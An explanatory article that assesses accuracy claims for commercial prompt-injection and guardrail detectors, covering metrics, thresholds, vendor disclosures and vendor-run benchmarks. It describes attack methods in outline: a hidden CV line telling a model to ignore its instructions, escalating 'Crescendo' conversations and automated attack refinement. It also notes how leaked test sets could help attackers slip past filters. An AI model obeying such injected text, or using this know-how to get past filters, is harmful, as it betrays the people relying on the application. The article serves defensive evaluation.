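# Accuracy claims of commercial guardrail and prompt-injection detection products

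## What these products do and how their accuracy is counted

A guardrail is a filter that sits outside a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. It inspects the model's input or output and can flag or block text. Companies buy guardrails because they now connect language models to customers, private documents and business software, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from those a stranger has slipped into its input. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a market listing last updated on 20 November 2026, has 17 such products, five of them open source or available in an open-source edition. Their functions vary widely, and Amazon's entry combines word filters, banned topics, removal of personal data, detection of attacks and checks for invented facts.

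Vendors advertise detection rates of 98% or 99% for these products. The usefulness of such a figure depends on which text the filter inspected, what it was looking for, and how the vendor counted right and wrong answers.

### Where the filter sits

The simplest arrangement has two checks. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a service that inspects the user's prompt before the model receives it and the model's response before the user receives it. Many applications also give the model material from outside the chat, such as web pages, emails or database search results, which needs its own check. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers four "intervention points": the user's input, the final output and, for agents (language models that act through other software), the agent's proposed request to a tool and the tool's response. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes "rails" for input, output,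 retrieved documents and the course of the conversation, of which input and output rails are the most common. Three checkpoints matter most for judging accuracy claims: what the user types, what the application fetches from documents and tools, and what the model writes.

All three checks apply when a recruiter asks an assistant to score a candidate's CV against a job description. The input check scans the request, finds nothing wrong and lets it through. The application then fetches the CV. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A check on fetched documents can catch that line before it reaches the model. If it doesn't, the model writes its assessment and the output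 check scans that. But an output check that looks for hate speech or leaked card numbers will not flag a recommendation of a weak candidate.

A detection rate therefore applies only to the checkpoint where it was measured. If a vendor tests its detector on typed prompts, the result applies to the input check and may not hold for a line hidden in a long CV. The rate also depends on how the customer configures the product. On Microsoft's platform, a customer can set an agent to scan user input but not tool responses, and the detection rate on tool responses is then zero regardless of how good the detector is.

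### Three jobs under one name

Content moderation looks for harmful material such as hate speech, sexual content and instructions for violence. Jailbreak detection looks for prompts worded to make a model produce content it is trained to refuse. Prompt-injection detection looks for text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. An injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if someone plants it in content the model reads, like the line in the CV.

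*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) uses separate detectors for prompt injection, jailbreaks and harmful content, which are very different problems. The injection detector checks whether an untrusted text tries to redirect the original task. The jailbreak detector checks whether an input tries to get past the model's safeguards to obtain unsafe content. The harmful-content detector checks whether a text contains material that would help someone do harm.

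For the same text, the answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answers to the others are no. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt-injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works: the attacker's text overrides a trusted instruction from the application or the user. If there is no such instruction to override, the text is not an injection, even if its wording is sinister. Text that makes a translation tool write computer code is an injection, even though the output is harmless. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions is harmful but involves no trick, so a detector built to find tricks may rightly let it pass.

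A product's score on one task is therefore no guide to its performance on another. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested Llama Guard 3-1B, a content-safety classifier from Meta, on prompt injections, and it caught 42% of them. That is poor for an injection filter, but it doesn't show how well the model recognises hate speech, which is closer to what Meta built it for. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the company's Prompt Guard 2 detectors label a prompt malicious only if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the content is harmful. A detector like this would miss many prompts in a test made of plainly worded harmful requests, even though it was working as designed.

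Vendors divide these jobs differently. Google Cloud has separate filters for harmful content but one filter for both injections and jailbreaks. Microsoft sorts attacks by their author, with one shield for what users type (formerly "jailbreak risk detection") and another for instructions that third parties plant in documents. Meta dropped its separate "injection" label after the first version of Prompt Guard because it found the category too broad to be useful. Independent testers Shire and Kim class Prompt Guard 2 as a general safety model, though Meta presents it as a detector of injections and jailbreaks. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of supervision systems, reports results separately for all three jobs, which is the safer practice. *AprielGuard* (2025) points out that handling the jobs separately often requires deployers to run several models or make several calls for each message.

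### From a text to a verdict

The core of a guardrail is a detector, a classifier that scores a text as attack or benign. In the examples that accompany Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the greeting "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a crude attempt to override the model's instructions scores 1.000. Most difficult cases fall between those extremes, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an input. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* reverses the scale, from 1 for a likely attack to 99 for a normal prompt, and lets the customer choose the threshold. Microsoft's Prompt Shields return only true or false, not a score.

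An attack can count as detected and still reach the model, because what to do with a flagged request is a separate choice. Cloudflare's customers can log the request, block it or present the sender with a challenge. Google Cloud recommends starting with its "inspect only" mode, which records a violation but lets the text continue. Microsoft's response format has separate "detected" and "filtered" fields, and the first can be true while the second is false.

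Errors can also be counted per segment or per document. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at a time (a token is about four characters), and Meta advises splitting longer texts into segments and scanning each one. A ten-segment document is then scanned in ten parts and flagged if any part is flagged. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of benign segments, and those errors were independent, it would flag almost 10% of benign ten-segment documents.

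Detectors come in three main designs. The oldest is a list of rules that flag certain keywords and text patterns. Shire and Kim built one as a lower bound for their tests. It caught 3.5% of the attacks in their ordinary test set with no false alarms, but it flagged 23% of a set of benign prompts that discussed security or resembled instructions. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

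Small fine-tuned classifiers are language models that developers train further on texts labelled as attacks or benign. Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, and Meta measured that the smaller one takes about 19 milliseconds to classify a text on a data-centre graphics processor.

The remaining design uses a general language model as a judge. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, instructing it to answer only "true" for a malicious prompt and "false" for a benign one. A newer variant, gpt-oss-safeguard, was released in October 2025 and labels text according to a policy that the deployer writes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used it to look for injections among opinion texts. Judges are flexible, but they tend to be slower and more expensive to run than a small classifier.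 Some tools combine several designs. For example, the open-source scanner Vigil uses both a fine-tuned classifier and a search for similar known attacks.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Whatever a detector's design, each of its verdicts on a labelled test set is one of four types. A flagged attack is a true positive (TP), and a missed attack is a false negative (FN). A flagged benign input is a false positive (FP), and a benign input that the detector lets through is a true negative (TN). All the usual measures are ratios calculated from these four counts.

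Suppose a test set holds 750 attacks and 250 benign inputs. One filter flags everything. Another catches 450 of the attacks and wrongly flags 5 of the benign inputs.

| Measure | Formula | Flags everything | Catches 450, wrongly flags 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall, true-positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 100% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 100% | 2% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 75% | 98.9% |
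| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 75% | 69.5% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) | 0.857 | 0.747 |

The filter that flags everything is useless because it blocks every legitimate user, yet it has the best detection rate, accuracy and F1. Its accuracy equals the share of attacks in the test set. If the mix is reversed, to 250 attacks and 750 benign inputs, the same filter's accuracy falls to 25% and its F1 to 0.4.

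F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, is often considered the fairer measure for lopsided data, and Palit and Woods describe it that way. This is true when attacks are rare, because a filter that flags nothing then has high accuracy but an F1 of zero. F1 is much less of a safeguard when attacks are the majority. The formula leaves out true negatives, so letting legitimate users through doesn't directly raise a filter's score, and a small benign set limits how far false alarms can lower precision.

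Palit and Woods tested tools they had identified in 2024 on 500 prompts, 75.8% of them malicious. A filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 75.8% accuracy and an F1 of about 0.86. In the run without the applications' own instructions attached, no security product reached either figure. Rebuff came closest, with 71.4% accuracy, but it wrongly flagged 68% of the benign prompts. Lakera Guard had only 60.8% accuracy, but it caught half of the attacks while flagging 5.7% of benign prompts, and Palit and Woods judged it the best performer. GPT-3.5-Turbo, used as a judge, did beat the flag-everything filter, with 84.8% accuracy, by flagging nearly all the malicious prompts and 44% of the benign ones. Palit and Woods considered a tool with that many false alarms unusable in practice, and they were right to set the accuracy ranking aside.

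Palit and Woods also report an "attack success rate", which is the share of attacks that a tool classes as benign, or 100% minus the detection rate. It does not measure whether the attacks would have worked on a language model.

### The threshold and the 1% rule

Detection rate and false-positive rate rise and fall together as the blocking threshold changes. Cloudflare's documentation describes three thresholds on its scale, where a lower score means a more likely attack. Blocking scores below 20 stops only the most obvious attempts, blocking below 30 is a middle course, and blocking below 50 stops more attacks but also more legitimate prompts. A vendor could truthfully publish three different detection rates for the same detector. Each threshold produces a pair of detection rate and false-positive rate, called an operating point, and a vendor that reports only one of the two rates can make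 it look as good as it likes by changing the threshold.

A threshold also doesn't mean the same thing from one detector to the next. Shire and Kim trained one classifier five times, changing only the random starting point, and chose the threshold that gave each copy its best F1 on a validation set. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so a score of 0.5 isn't comparable even between near-identical models.

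A common remedy is to compare detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate. To measure detection at 1% false positives, the tester sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of the benign inputs exceed, then counts the attacks that score higher. This requires a large benign set. In the example above, 1% of the 250 benign inputs is only 2.5 inputs, so one oddly worded prompt could shift the threshold noticeably.

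Meta's first Prompt Guard had an area under the curve of 0.987 on English text, and the 86-million-parameter version of its Prompt Guard 2 had 0.998. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, so by this measure the two models look almost equally good. But at 1% false positives, the older model caught 21.2% of attacks and the newer one 97.5%. The area summarises performance over every possible threshold, including many that no business would tolerate, while the catch rate at 1% false positives measures performance only at a strict threshold. All these figures come from Meta's own private benchmark of jailbreaks, and they don't measure how well the detectors find instructions hidden in documents.

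Even this measure depends on which benign inputs the tester chose. Shire and Kim's strongest in-house detector averaged an F1 of 0.988 on its ordinary test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the benign inputs there, close to the 1% standard. At the same threshold, it flagged 31% of the benign prompts they had selected from public collections for touching on security, instructions or the behaviour of language models.

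## What vendors claim and what they disclose

When the cybersecurity company Check Point announced on 16 September 2025 that it was buying the guardrail maker Lakera, it said Lakera's platform had detection rates "above 98 percent", false positives "below 0.5 percent" and a delay of under 50 milliseconds (Check Point, 2025). This claim is better than most because it includes both a detection rate and a false-positive rate. But Check Point doesn't describe the test, including what texts it used, how many there were, or what threshold the testers chose.

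In *Evaluating Lakera Guard*, its guide for prospective customers, Lakera says that a successful evaluation typically achieves a false-positive rate of about 0.1% on the customer's own traffic, with a delay of under 150 milliseconds. That false-positive rate is a fifth of the press release's ceiling, and the delay limit is three times as long. Both sets of figures could be true, but they describe different situations, and a buyer needs to know which one a figure comes from. Customers reach the 0.1% after Lakera's staff have helped them choose settings and remove causes of false positives, and the 150 milliseconds may include network time.

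According to the guide, Lakera Guard has four sensitivity levels, from L1 (lenient) to L4 (strict), and Lakera advises customers not to evaluate the product with the default policy, which is the strictest. Check Point doesn't say which level produced the 98%, or whether the same level produced the 0.5%. If the two rates came from different levels, no customer could get both at once. Lakera's criteria for a successful evaluation include "comprehensive protection across all relevant threat types" but no detection rate.

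### How CrowdStrike's 99% changed

On the same day as Check Point's announcement, CrowdStrike (2025), another security company, said it was buying Pangea. It claimed that Pangea's filter had "up to 99% efficacy at sub-30ms latency" against direct and indirect prompt injections, jailbreaks and "malicious entities". In a footnote, CrowdStrike attributed the figures to internal benchmark tests on a "GPU-based edge deployment", meaning graphics processors placed close to the user.

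CrowdStrike omitted the figures when it launched the resulting product, Falcon AI Detection and Response, on 15 December 2025. Its press release that day included no detection rate or latency, and in a blog post it promised only "high detection efficacy and low latency". In 2026 CrowdStrike published figures again, in a different form. On its Australian page for the product, now called Falcon Guardian, it advertises 99% "detection efficacy of prompt attacks" and a latency of 100 milliseconds or less.

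CrowdStrike has dropped the words "up to", and the latency ceiling has more than tripled. The footnote still refers to internal benchmark testing but no longer mentions the hardware. CrowdStrike doesn't explain the slower figure, which could come from different hardware, longer inputs or a larger detector. A larger detector would mean that the detector behind the 99% had changed too.

CrowdStrike's 99% figure has not changed in a year, while the number of injection techniques the company says it covers has risen from more than 180 to more than 200. A new test may have given the same result, or the figure may describe an older version of the product. CrowdStrike gives no test date or version number, so a buyer can't tell which. A later US page for the same product gives neither a detection rate nor a latency.

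Claims like this tend to lose their qualifications when others repeat them. The trade publication ChannelE2E reported that Pangea's defences "have been shown" to block attacks with up to 99% efficacy, but CrowdStrike had offered only a summary of its own unpublished test.

### Percentages without a starting point

Amazon Web Services (AWS) mostly publishes improvements. In June 2025 it added a Standard tier to its filtering service, Bedrock Guardrails, and the older version became the Classic tier. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) describes the Standard tier as better at understanding context and handling typing errors. AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) reports a 30% improvement in recall (the detection rate) on prompt attacks and a 16% gain in balanced accuracy for the Standard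 tier, "according to our tests". Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign inputs that the filter lets through.

AWS doesn't say what the Classic tier's recall was. If it was 50%, a 30% improvement could mean 80% (a rise of 30 percentage points) or 65% (30% more than before). The first reading fits AWS's other statements reasonably well. Balanced accuracy gives recall half the weight, so a 30-point rise in recall would add 15 points, and the sixteenth point would come from a fall of about 2 points in the false-positive rate. AWS does say that this rate is lower in the new tier. Even on this reading, the buyer learns how much recall improved but not what the new tier's recall is.

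The product documentation gives less detail. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes the Standard tier's handling of prompt attacks as "more robust than Classic tier" and the Classic tier's as "established performance". AWS's main product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, does give a figure of 99%, but it applies to a feature that checks whether a model's answers are factually correct, not to attack detection.

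### Claims without a number

Microsoft's documentation gives no detection rate for Prompt Shields, its detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections. The *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety, the service that includes Prompt Shields, explains that because customers use the service in different ways, "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy". The note deals with filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, but the reasoning applies at least as well to attacks. Microsoft tells customers to measure their own error rates and suggests starting with 50 examples per category, which is enough to expose a badly configured filter but too few to confirm a false-positive rate of 1%.

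Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation lists eight languages on which the company trained and tested the detector, but doesn't include the test results. It advises customers to run their own tests in every case. Microsoft's marketing piece *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* promises "an unparalleled level of protection" and "fewer false positives", but doesn't give a baseline for the comparison.

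Google Cloud also avoids numbers. Customers of its Model Armor service choose how confident the filter must be before it reports a violation, with settings that range from "HIGH" for the most certain cases to "LOW_AND_ABOVE" for any level of suspicion. Customers can tell from these labels which setting will flag more text, but not how many attacks each would catch.

According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, the company upgraded the injection and jailbreak filter for its Mumbai and Singapore regions on 30 January 2026 to "improve detection accuracy and reduce the rate of false positives". In July, it used the same words about an upgrade to its harmful-content filter. It gave no figures for either upgrade. The entries still show buyers that a filter can change several times a year under one product name, and that an upgrade may apply only to some regions. A detection rate measured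 in one region in 2025 may therefore not describe the filter a customer gets in another region in 2026. Google lets customers set the filter version, so a customer who measures a rate can keep using the version they tested.

Declining to publish a universal rate is more defensible than publishing an unexplained 99%. A single figure can mislead, as the gap between the results on Shire and Kim's two sets of benign prompts showed. That is a reason to publish several results, each with a description of its test, rather than none.

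### Smaller vendors that disclose more

NeuralTrust, a smaller guardrail vendor, published results in July 2026 from a jailbreak test of 21,600 inputs, half of them benign, in nine languages. At a flagging threshold of 0.95, the strictest it published, the company reports that its detector caught 91.2% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.1% of benign inputs. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 raised detection only to 92.0%. NeuralTrust also discloses as a limitation that it tested its indirect-injection detector on held-out portions of the same collections it used for training. Such texts tend to resemble the training examples, so those scores probably overstate the detector's accuracy.

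Alice, another AI security company, reports a precision of 0.890, an F1 of 0.857 and a false-positive rate of 5.4% from a 2025 comparison on more than 28,000 prompts. If the precision and F1 come from the same counts, they imply a detection rate of about 83%.

NeuralTrust and Alice both ran their own tests, which creates problems. Still, the vendors that disclose the most here report detection rates of 91% and about 83%, while those that disclose the least report 98% and 99%. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and their tests may have differed greatly in difficulty. But a buyer who picks the highest advertised figure will tend to favour the vendor that has explained least.

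### What "efficacy" could mean

CrowdStrike doesn't define "efficacy", which isn't a standard measure of a classifier. "Detection efficacy of prompt attacks" most naturally means the detection rate, so 99% would mean the filter misses one attack in a hundred. But a vendor could also use "efficacy" to mean accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, and the two measures can differ widely.

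In a hypothetical test with 1,000 attacks and 9,000 benign prompts, a detector catches 910 attacks and wrongly flags 10 benign prompts.

| Reading of "efficacy" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 910 / 1,000 | 91.0% |
| Accuracy | (910 + 8,990) / 10,000 | 99.0% |
| Precision | 910 / (910 + 10) | 98.9% |

Two of the three readings round to 99%, but the detector missed 90 attacks. A detector that caught 99% of attacks would have missed 10.

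Another reading comes from medicine, where a vaccine's efficacy is the percentage by which it reduces cases of a disease, compared with no vaccine. A guardrail's efficacy would be the percentage by which it reduces successful attacks. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 attacks would work on an unprotected model, which refuses the other 800 by itself. A filter that blocks 198 of those 200 has an efficacy of 99%, but if it misses all of the other 800, its detection rate is 19.8%. Efficacy may be the measure a customer cares about most, but it depends on the model behind the filter, so a vendor that used it would have to name that model.

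For harmful content in the 14 most common languages, AWS reports over 78% recall and over 88% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy, whose formula AWS publishes, is the average of recall and the share of benign inputs let through. If the figures were exactly 78% and 88%, the filter would have let through 98% of benign inputs. In a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign texts, it would catch 780 harmful texts, miss 220 and raise 20 false alarms. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who mistook the 88% for a detection rate would expect 120 misses instead of 220.

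AWS has described one figure for Bedrock Guardrails in two ways. Its product page says the service helps customers "block up to 88%" of harmful text and images, which sounds like a detection rate. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*, a 2025 AWS blog post, says the service detects such content "with up to 88% accuracy". Accuracy normally includes correct verdicts on harmless content, so the two figures match only by coincidence or if AWS is using one of the terms loosely. "Up to" weakens both claims because it gives the best result and no lower limit.

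### What the claims leave out

The table below sets out what these vendors state alongside their claims. "No" means that the vendor doesn't give the detail with the claim.

| Detail | Check Point, Sept 2025 | CrowdStrike, Sept 2025 | CrowdStrike, 2026 | AWS, June 2025, prompt attacks | AWS, June 2025, harmful content | NeuralTrust, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Detection above 98% | Up to 99% "efficacy" | 99% "detection efficacy" | Recall up 30% | Recall over 78% | Detection 91.2% |
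| Test set | No | No | No | No | Languages only | In outline |
| Types of attack | No | Injections, jailbreaks, "malicious entities" | "Prompt attacks" | Jailbreaks and injections | Harmful content, not attacks | Jailbreaks, in eight families |
| Number of samples | No | No | No | No | No | 21,600 |
| Threshold | No | No | No | No | No | 0.95 |
| False-positive rate | Below 0.5% | No | No | "Lower", no figure | About 2%, by calculation | 2.1% |
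| Product version | No | No | No | Standard tier | Standard tier | Jailbreak detector |
| Date of test | No | No | No | No | No | July 2026 |
| Who ran the test | No | In-house | In-house | AWS | AWS | NeuralTrust |

None of the three larger companies states how many samples it used. A rate of 99% could mean detecting 99 of 100 attacks or 9,900 of 10,000. Sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 94.6% to 99.8% for the smaller test and 98.8% to 99.2% for the larger one. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the sample contained unusually easy attacks.

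The vendors also don't state a threshold, although their products have adjustable settings. According to AWS's *GuardrailChecksPromptAttackResultEntry*, Bedrock's API returns a severity score between 0 and 1 for jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. AWS publishes its recall figures without saying what score counted as a detection.

Naming the types of attack matters because a combined figure can hide a weak result on one type. CrowdStrike's September figure covered injections and jailbreaks together with "malicious entities", such as known bad web addresses. A filter can look up a known address in a list, which is far easier than recognising a newly worded injection. If such addresses made up much of the test, a high overall score would not show how well the product detects injections and jailbreaks.

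Some vendors complain about these gaps themselves. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* points out that two products can both advertise an F1 of 95% without disclosing how they reached it. One vendor might have tuned its threshold separately for each test set, and another might have tested on texts that overlap with its training data. Constellation Network sells a competing filter and was promoting its own benchmark, so it had an interest in casting doubt on its rivals' numbers. Still, the complaint applies to the claims in the table, because a buyer could not rule out either practice for Check Point, CrowdStrike or AWS.

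The market listing by Agent Security Index does not yet fill the gaps either. The index plans to run its own laboratory tests, but on 20 November 2026 it still marked them as pending for all 17 products. Other researchers have independently tested some of these products.

### The case for secrecy

Check Point and CrowdStrike don't explain why they left the tests out of their announcements, but vendors have good reasons to keep their test prompts private. An attacker who had the prompts could see which kinds of wording the vendor had prepared for and look for others. If the vendor also published the verdict on each prompt, the attacker would have a list of prompts that get through.

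Publishing a test set also makes it less useful for later testing, because developers may train their detectors on it, deliberately or by accident. Scores then rise without the detectors getting any better at recognising new attacks. Lakera also warns customers that some public sets have wrong labels or contain material unrelated to AI security, such as biased language.

The third consideration is privacy. The best benign test data would be real customer messages, because that is where false alarms do damage, but those messages can contain personal details and business secrets. Sometimes the vendor doesn't have them either. According to Check Point's privacy data sheet for its guardrails (2026), personal data stays in the customer's environment when the customer hosts the filter, unless the customer needs support or agrees to share it. Check Point therefore can't publish false-positive rates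 for traffic it doesn't receive.

Vendors can keep their test prompts private and still disclose the number of prompts, the proportion that were benign, the sensitivity level, the false-positive rate, the product version, the test date, who ran the test and how they define "efficacy". None of these details would help an attacker word a better prompt. Meta kept the jailbreak benchmark for its Prompt Guard 2 detectors private but still published their detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate. NeuralTrust has published its thresholds.

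It is less clear whether vendors should publish detection rates for each type of attack. Naming the types tells attackers little, and CrowdStrike already publishes a taxonomy of injection methods as marketing material. But if a vendor revealed that its filter caught 99% of one type and 60% of another, attackers would know to concentrate on the second. A vendor could reasonably withhold that breakdown from the public and show it to serious buyers under a confidentiality agreement. Lakera already offers evaluation datasets to prospective customers, so some private sharing is evidently practical, though a customer who relies on the vendor's dataset still lets the vendor choose the test cases.

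The secrecy arguments therefore don't explain most of the "No" entries in the table, and commercial incentives are a likelier reason. An unqualified 99% looks better in an advertisement than 91.2% at a stated threshold with 2.1% false positives, and a company that disclosed the missing details before its competitors did would probably have to publish a lower number.

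## Benchmarks that vendors build and run

Several vendors test their own filter and a few rivals on the same texts and publish a ranking. These rankings should answer some of the questions that press releases leave open, because every product faces the same test. However, each vendor writes its own test and rules, because there is "no common standard" for evaluating guardrail models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*.

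### Where the maker's choices enter

A vendor starts by collecting attacks from public datasets or its own records, or by having a language model write them. If these attacks resemble those in the training data for the vendor's filter, that filter has an advantage. The vendor then adds benign texts, which may be everyday chat or harder cases such as harmless questions about hacking, and decides what share of the mix will be attacks.

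The vendor also chooses which rival products to test, and which versions and settings to use. It knows how to configure its own product well, but it may leave a rival's product on a setting that the rival's engineers would have changed.

Finally, the vendor chooses the scoring rule. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) gives results for Alice's own detector and five others on the same prompts.

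| Product | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 82.6% | 5.4% | 89.0% | 0.857 | 0.876 |
| ProtectAI | 72.3% | 27.5% | 58.0% | 0.643 | 0.604 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 51.1% | 7.0% | 79.3% | 0.621 | 0.714 |
| Bedrock | 46.3% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 0.561 | 0.643 |
| Deepset | 95.5% | 77.0% | 39.5% | 0.558 | 0.447 |
| Azure | 27.3% | 2.8% | 83.8% | 0.412 | 0.593 |

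Alice has the highest precision, F1 and F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight than detection. Deepset's open-source detector has the highest detection rate, but it flagged more than three-quarters of the benign prompts. Azure has the best false-positive result and the lowest F1. ProtectAI ranks second on F1, but Prompt Guard 2 takes second place on F0.5 because it raised about a quarter as many false positives as ProtectAI.

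### Lakera's PINT

Lakera launched its Prompt Injection Test, or PINT, with 3,007 English inputs in five categories. Two categories contain attacks, one from public datasets and the other from Lakera's own database, which includes entries from Gandalf, a game in which players attack a language model. A third contains "hard negatives", benign texts with words or patterns that often appear in injections, to test for over-defence. The other two contain genuine messages to chatbots and public documents from the internet. Some inputs test whether a filter can handle long texts.

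This mix is sensible. Lakera published the evaluation code and results but keeps the inputs private so that developers can't train on them. In *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, Lakera cites Goodhart's law (a measure stops being useful once people aim for it) and argues that developers have overfitted to every public benchmark, so 99% accuracy on one of them doesn't make a filter an effective defence.

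Keeping the data private guards against that, but it also prevents anyone without access from Lakera from looking for wrong labels or judging how hard the attacks are. Lakera promises never to train its filter "directly" on PINT inputs, which still allows training on similar ones. Its product page, *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications*, lists Gandalf among the sources of the filter's capabilities.

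The launch announcement doesn't give a formula for the PINT score. Lakera says the ratio of benign to malicious inputs closely mirrors what it observes in the real world, so most of the inputs are probably benign and the choice of formula matters. For example, if attacks made up 10% of the inputs, a filter that caught 70% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the benign inputs would score 96.1% by plain accuracy but 84.5% by balanced accuracy.

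Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*, cite a PINT score of 92.5461% for Lakera Guard and take it to mean that the filter misjudged about 7.5% of the inputs. But no whole number of correct answers out of 3,007 gives that score. The closest are 2,782, which gives 92.5175%, and 2,783, which gives 92.5507%. Either the formula weights some inputs more than others, or Lakera had changed the size of the test. In both cases the share of wrong verdicts could differ from 7.5%.

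Lakera advertises an undated PINT score of 97.7% on its product page. The two scores could describe different versions of the filter or of the test. Lakera designed PINT so that it could replace the dataset if developers began to overfit to it, and a lower score on a harder replacement would not mean the filter had got worse. Without a test date and dataset version for each score, a buyer can treat both only as past results.

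Readers can trace which version of a test produced a score even if the test is private. Shire and Kim froze their test sets and published checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. Lakera could publish a checksum beside each PINT score without revealing any inputs.

The product page also gives a false-positive rate of 0.16%, which may not come from PINT, though a reader could easily assume it does. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a benchmark paper from Lakera's competitor Constellation Network, traces Lakera's advertised rates of 0.1% to 0.2% to a different internal test, in which the filter was calibrated for each customer. If the paper is right, the 97.7% and the 0.16% don't describe a single operating point.

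### GuardionAI's leaderboard

GuardionAI sells ModernGuard, the top-ranked filter in its own *Agent Security Benchmark*, yet describes the benchmark as "independent". The detailed leaderboard has results for four products.

| Product | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGuard (GuardionAI) | 84.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 0.863 |
| Prompt Shield (Azure) | 27.9% | 2.4% | 93.5% | 0.430 |
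| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | 10.7% | 4.7% | 76.4% | 0.187 |
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | 5.7% | 0.3% | 96.3% | 0.108 |

GuardionAI also lists Lakera Guard, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and two other products, but gives no results for them.

ModernGuard caught about 15 times as many attacks as Bedrock, but it also flagged 54 times as many benign texts (16.3% versus 0.3%). ModernGuard may well be the better detector, but to show that, GuardionAI would have to report ModernGuard's detection rate at 0.3% false positives, or Bedrock's at 16.3%.

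Ranking by F1 hides this trade-off because most of the texts were attacks. Each row's precision, detection rate and false-positive rate imply that attacks made up 55% to 59% of the texts. A filter that flagged everything would therefore have an F1 of at least 0.71, far above the scores of all three cloud products. A filter like Azure's, which catches 28% of attacks and rarely flags legitimate text, could still be useful as one layer among several.

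GuardionAI has also published a second set of figures that contradicts the first. The documentation for its newer model, *ModernGuard-1*, includes a January 2026 version of the leaderboard. The precision figures now appear in a column headed "English" and the detection rates in one headed "Multilingual". The new version lists Bedrock's false-negative rate, the share of attacks it missed, as 5.1% instead of 94.3%. Yet Bedrock's overall F1 is still 10.8%, which is impossible with so few misses and the 1.9% false-positive rate in the same row.

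The original leaderboard is more credible than the newer version because each product's F1 is consistent with its listed precision and detection rate. But the company has published both 5.7% and the equivalent of 94.9% for the same rival, so it can't have checked its tables carefully. ModernGuard-1 ranks first in the newer version, with an F1 of 96.3%.

### Why Bedrock's scores differ so much

Other testers have published very different results for Bedrock. The *2025 benchmarks report* from Fiddler AI, another vendor, gives Bedrock's best F1 on jailbreaks as 0.92. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, from the consultancy Wavestone, reports that the cloud providers' guardrails each blocked between 95% and 97% of prompts. Johnston's figure of 46.3% lies between these results and GuardionAI's 5.7%.

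Some of the spread comes from the choice of metric, because false alarms affect F1 but not the share of prompts blocked. But the metric can't explain the gap between Fiddler AI's and GuardionAI's results, because both report F1. Bedrock's F1 of 0.92 in one test means it caught at least 85% of the attacks, even if its precision was perfect. In the other test, it caught fewer than 6%.

The test data are a likelier cause. Fiddler AI used public jailbreak datasets. GuardionAI used 30 categories of attack, delivered in three ways:

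- single prompts with no earlier conversation
- "Crescendo" conversations, which begin harmlessly and escalate over several turns
- an automated method that generates variations of an attack and refines them according to the model's responses

GuardionAI doesn't explain whether it labelled every turn of the escalating conversations as an attack or submitted only the final turn. If it labelled every turn, a filter that rightly passed the harmless opening would be recorded as missing several attacks. If it submitted only the final turn, the filter would have lacked the context that made that turn suspicious.

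The language of the prompts could matter just as much. Johnston reports an F1 for Bedrock of 0.382 on French prompts, 0.229 on Dutch and 0.011 on Chinese. GuardionAI says its benchmark covers several languages but doesn't give the share of each, and a test with many Chinese prompts could bring Bedrock's detection rate close to zero.

The product version probably isn't the main reason the scores differ. AWS introduced its Standard tier in June 2025, so Fiddler AI's April test must have used the older version, which scored 0.92. Johnston and GuardionAI don't name the tier they tested. If they used the newer one, the lower scores they report would be hard to reconcile with AWS's claim of a 30% improvement, unless the attacks were much harder or the settings much more lenient.

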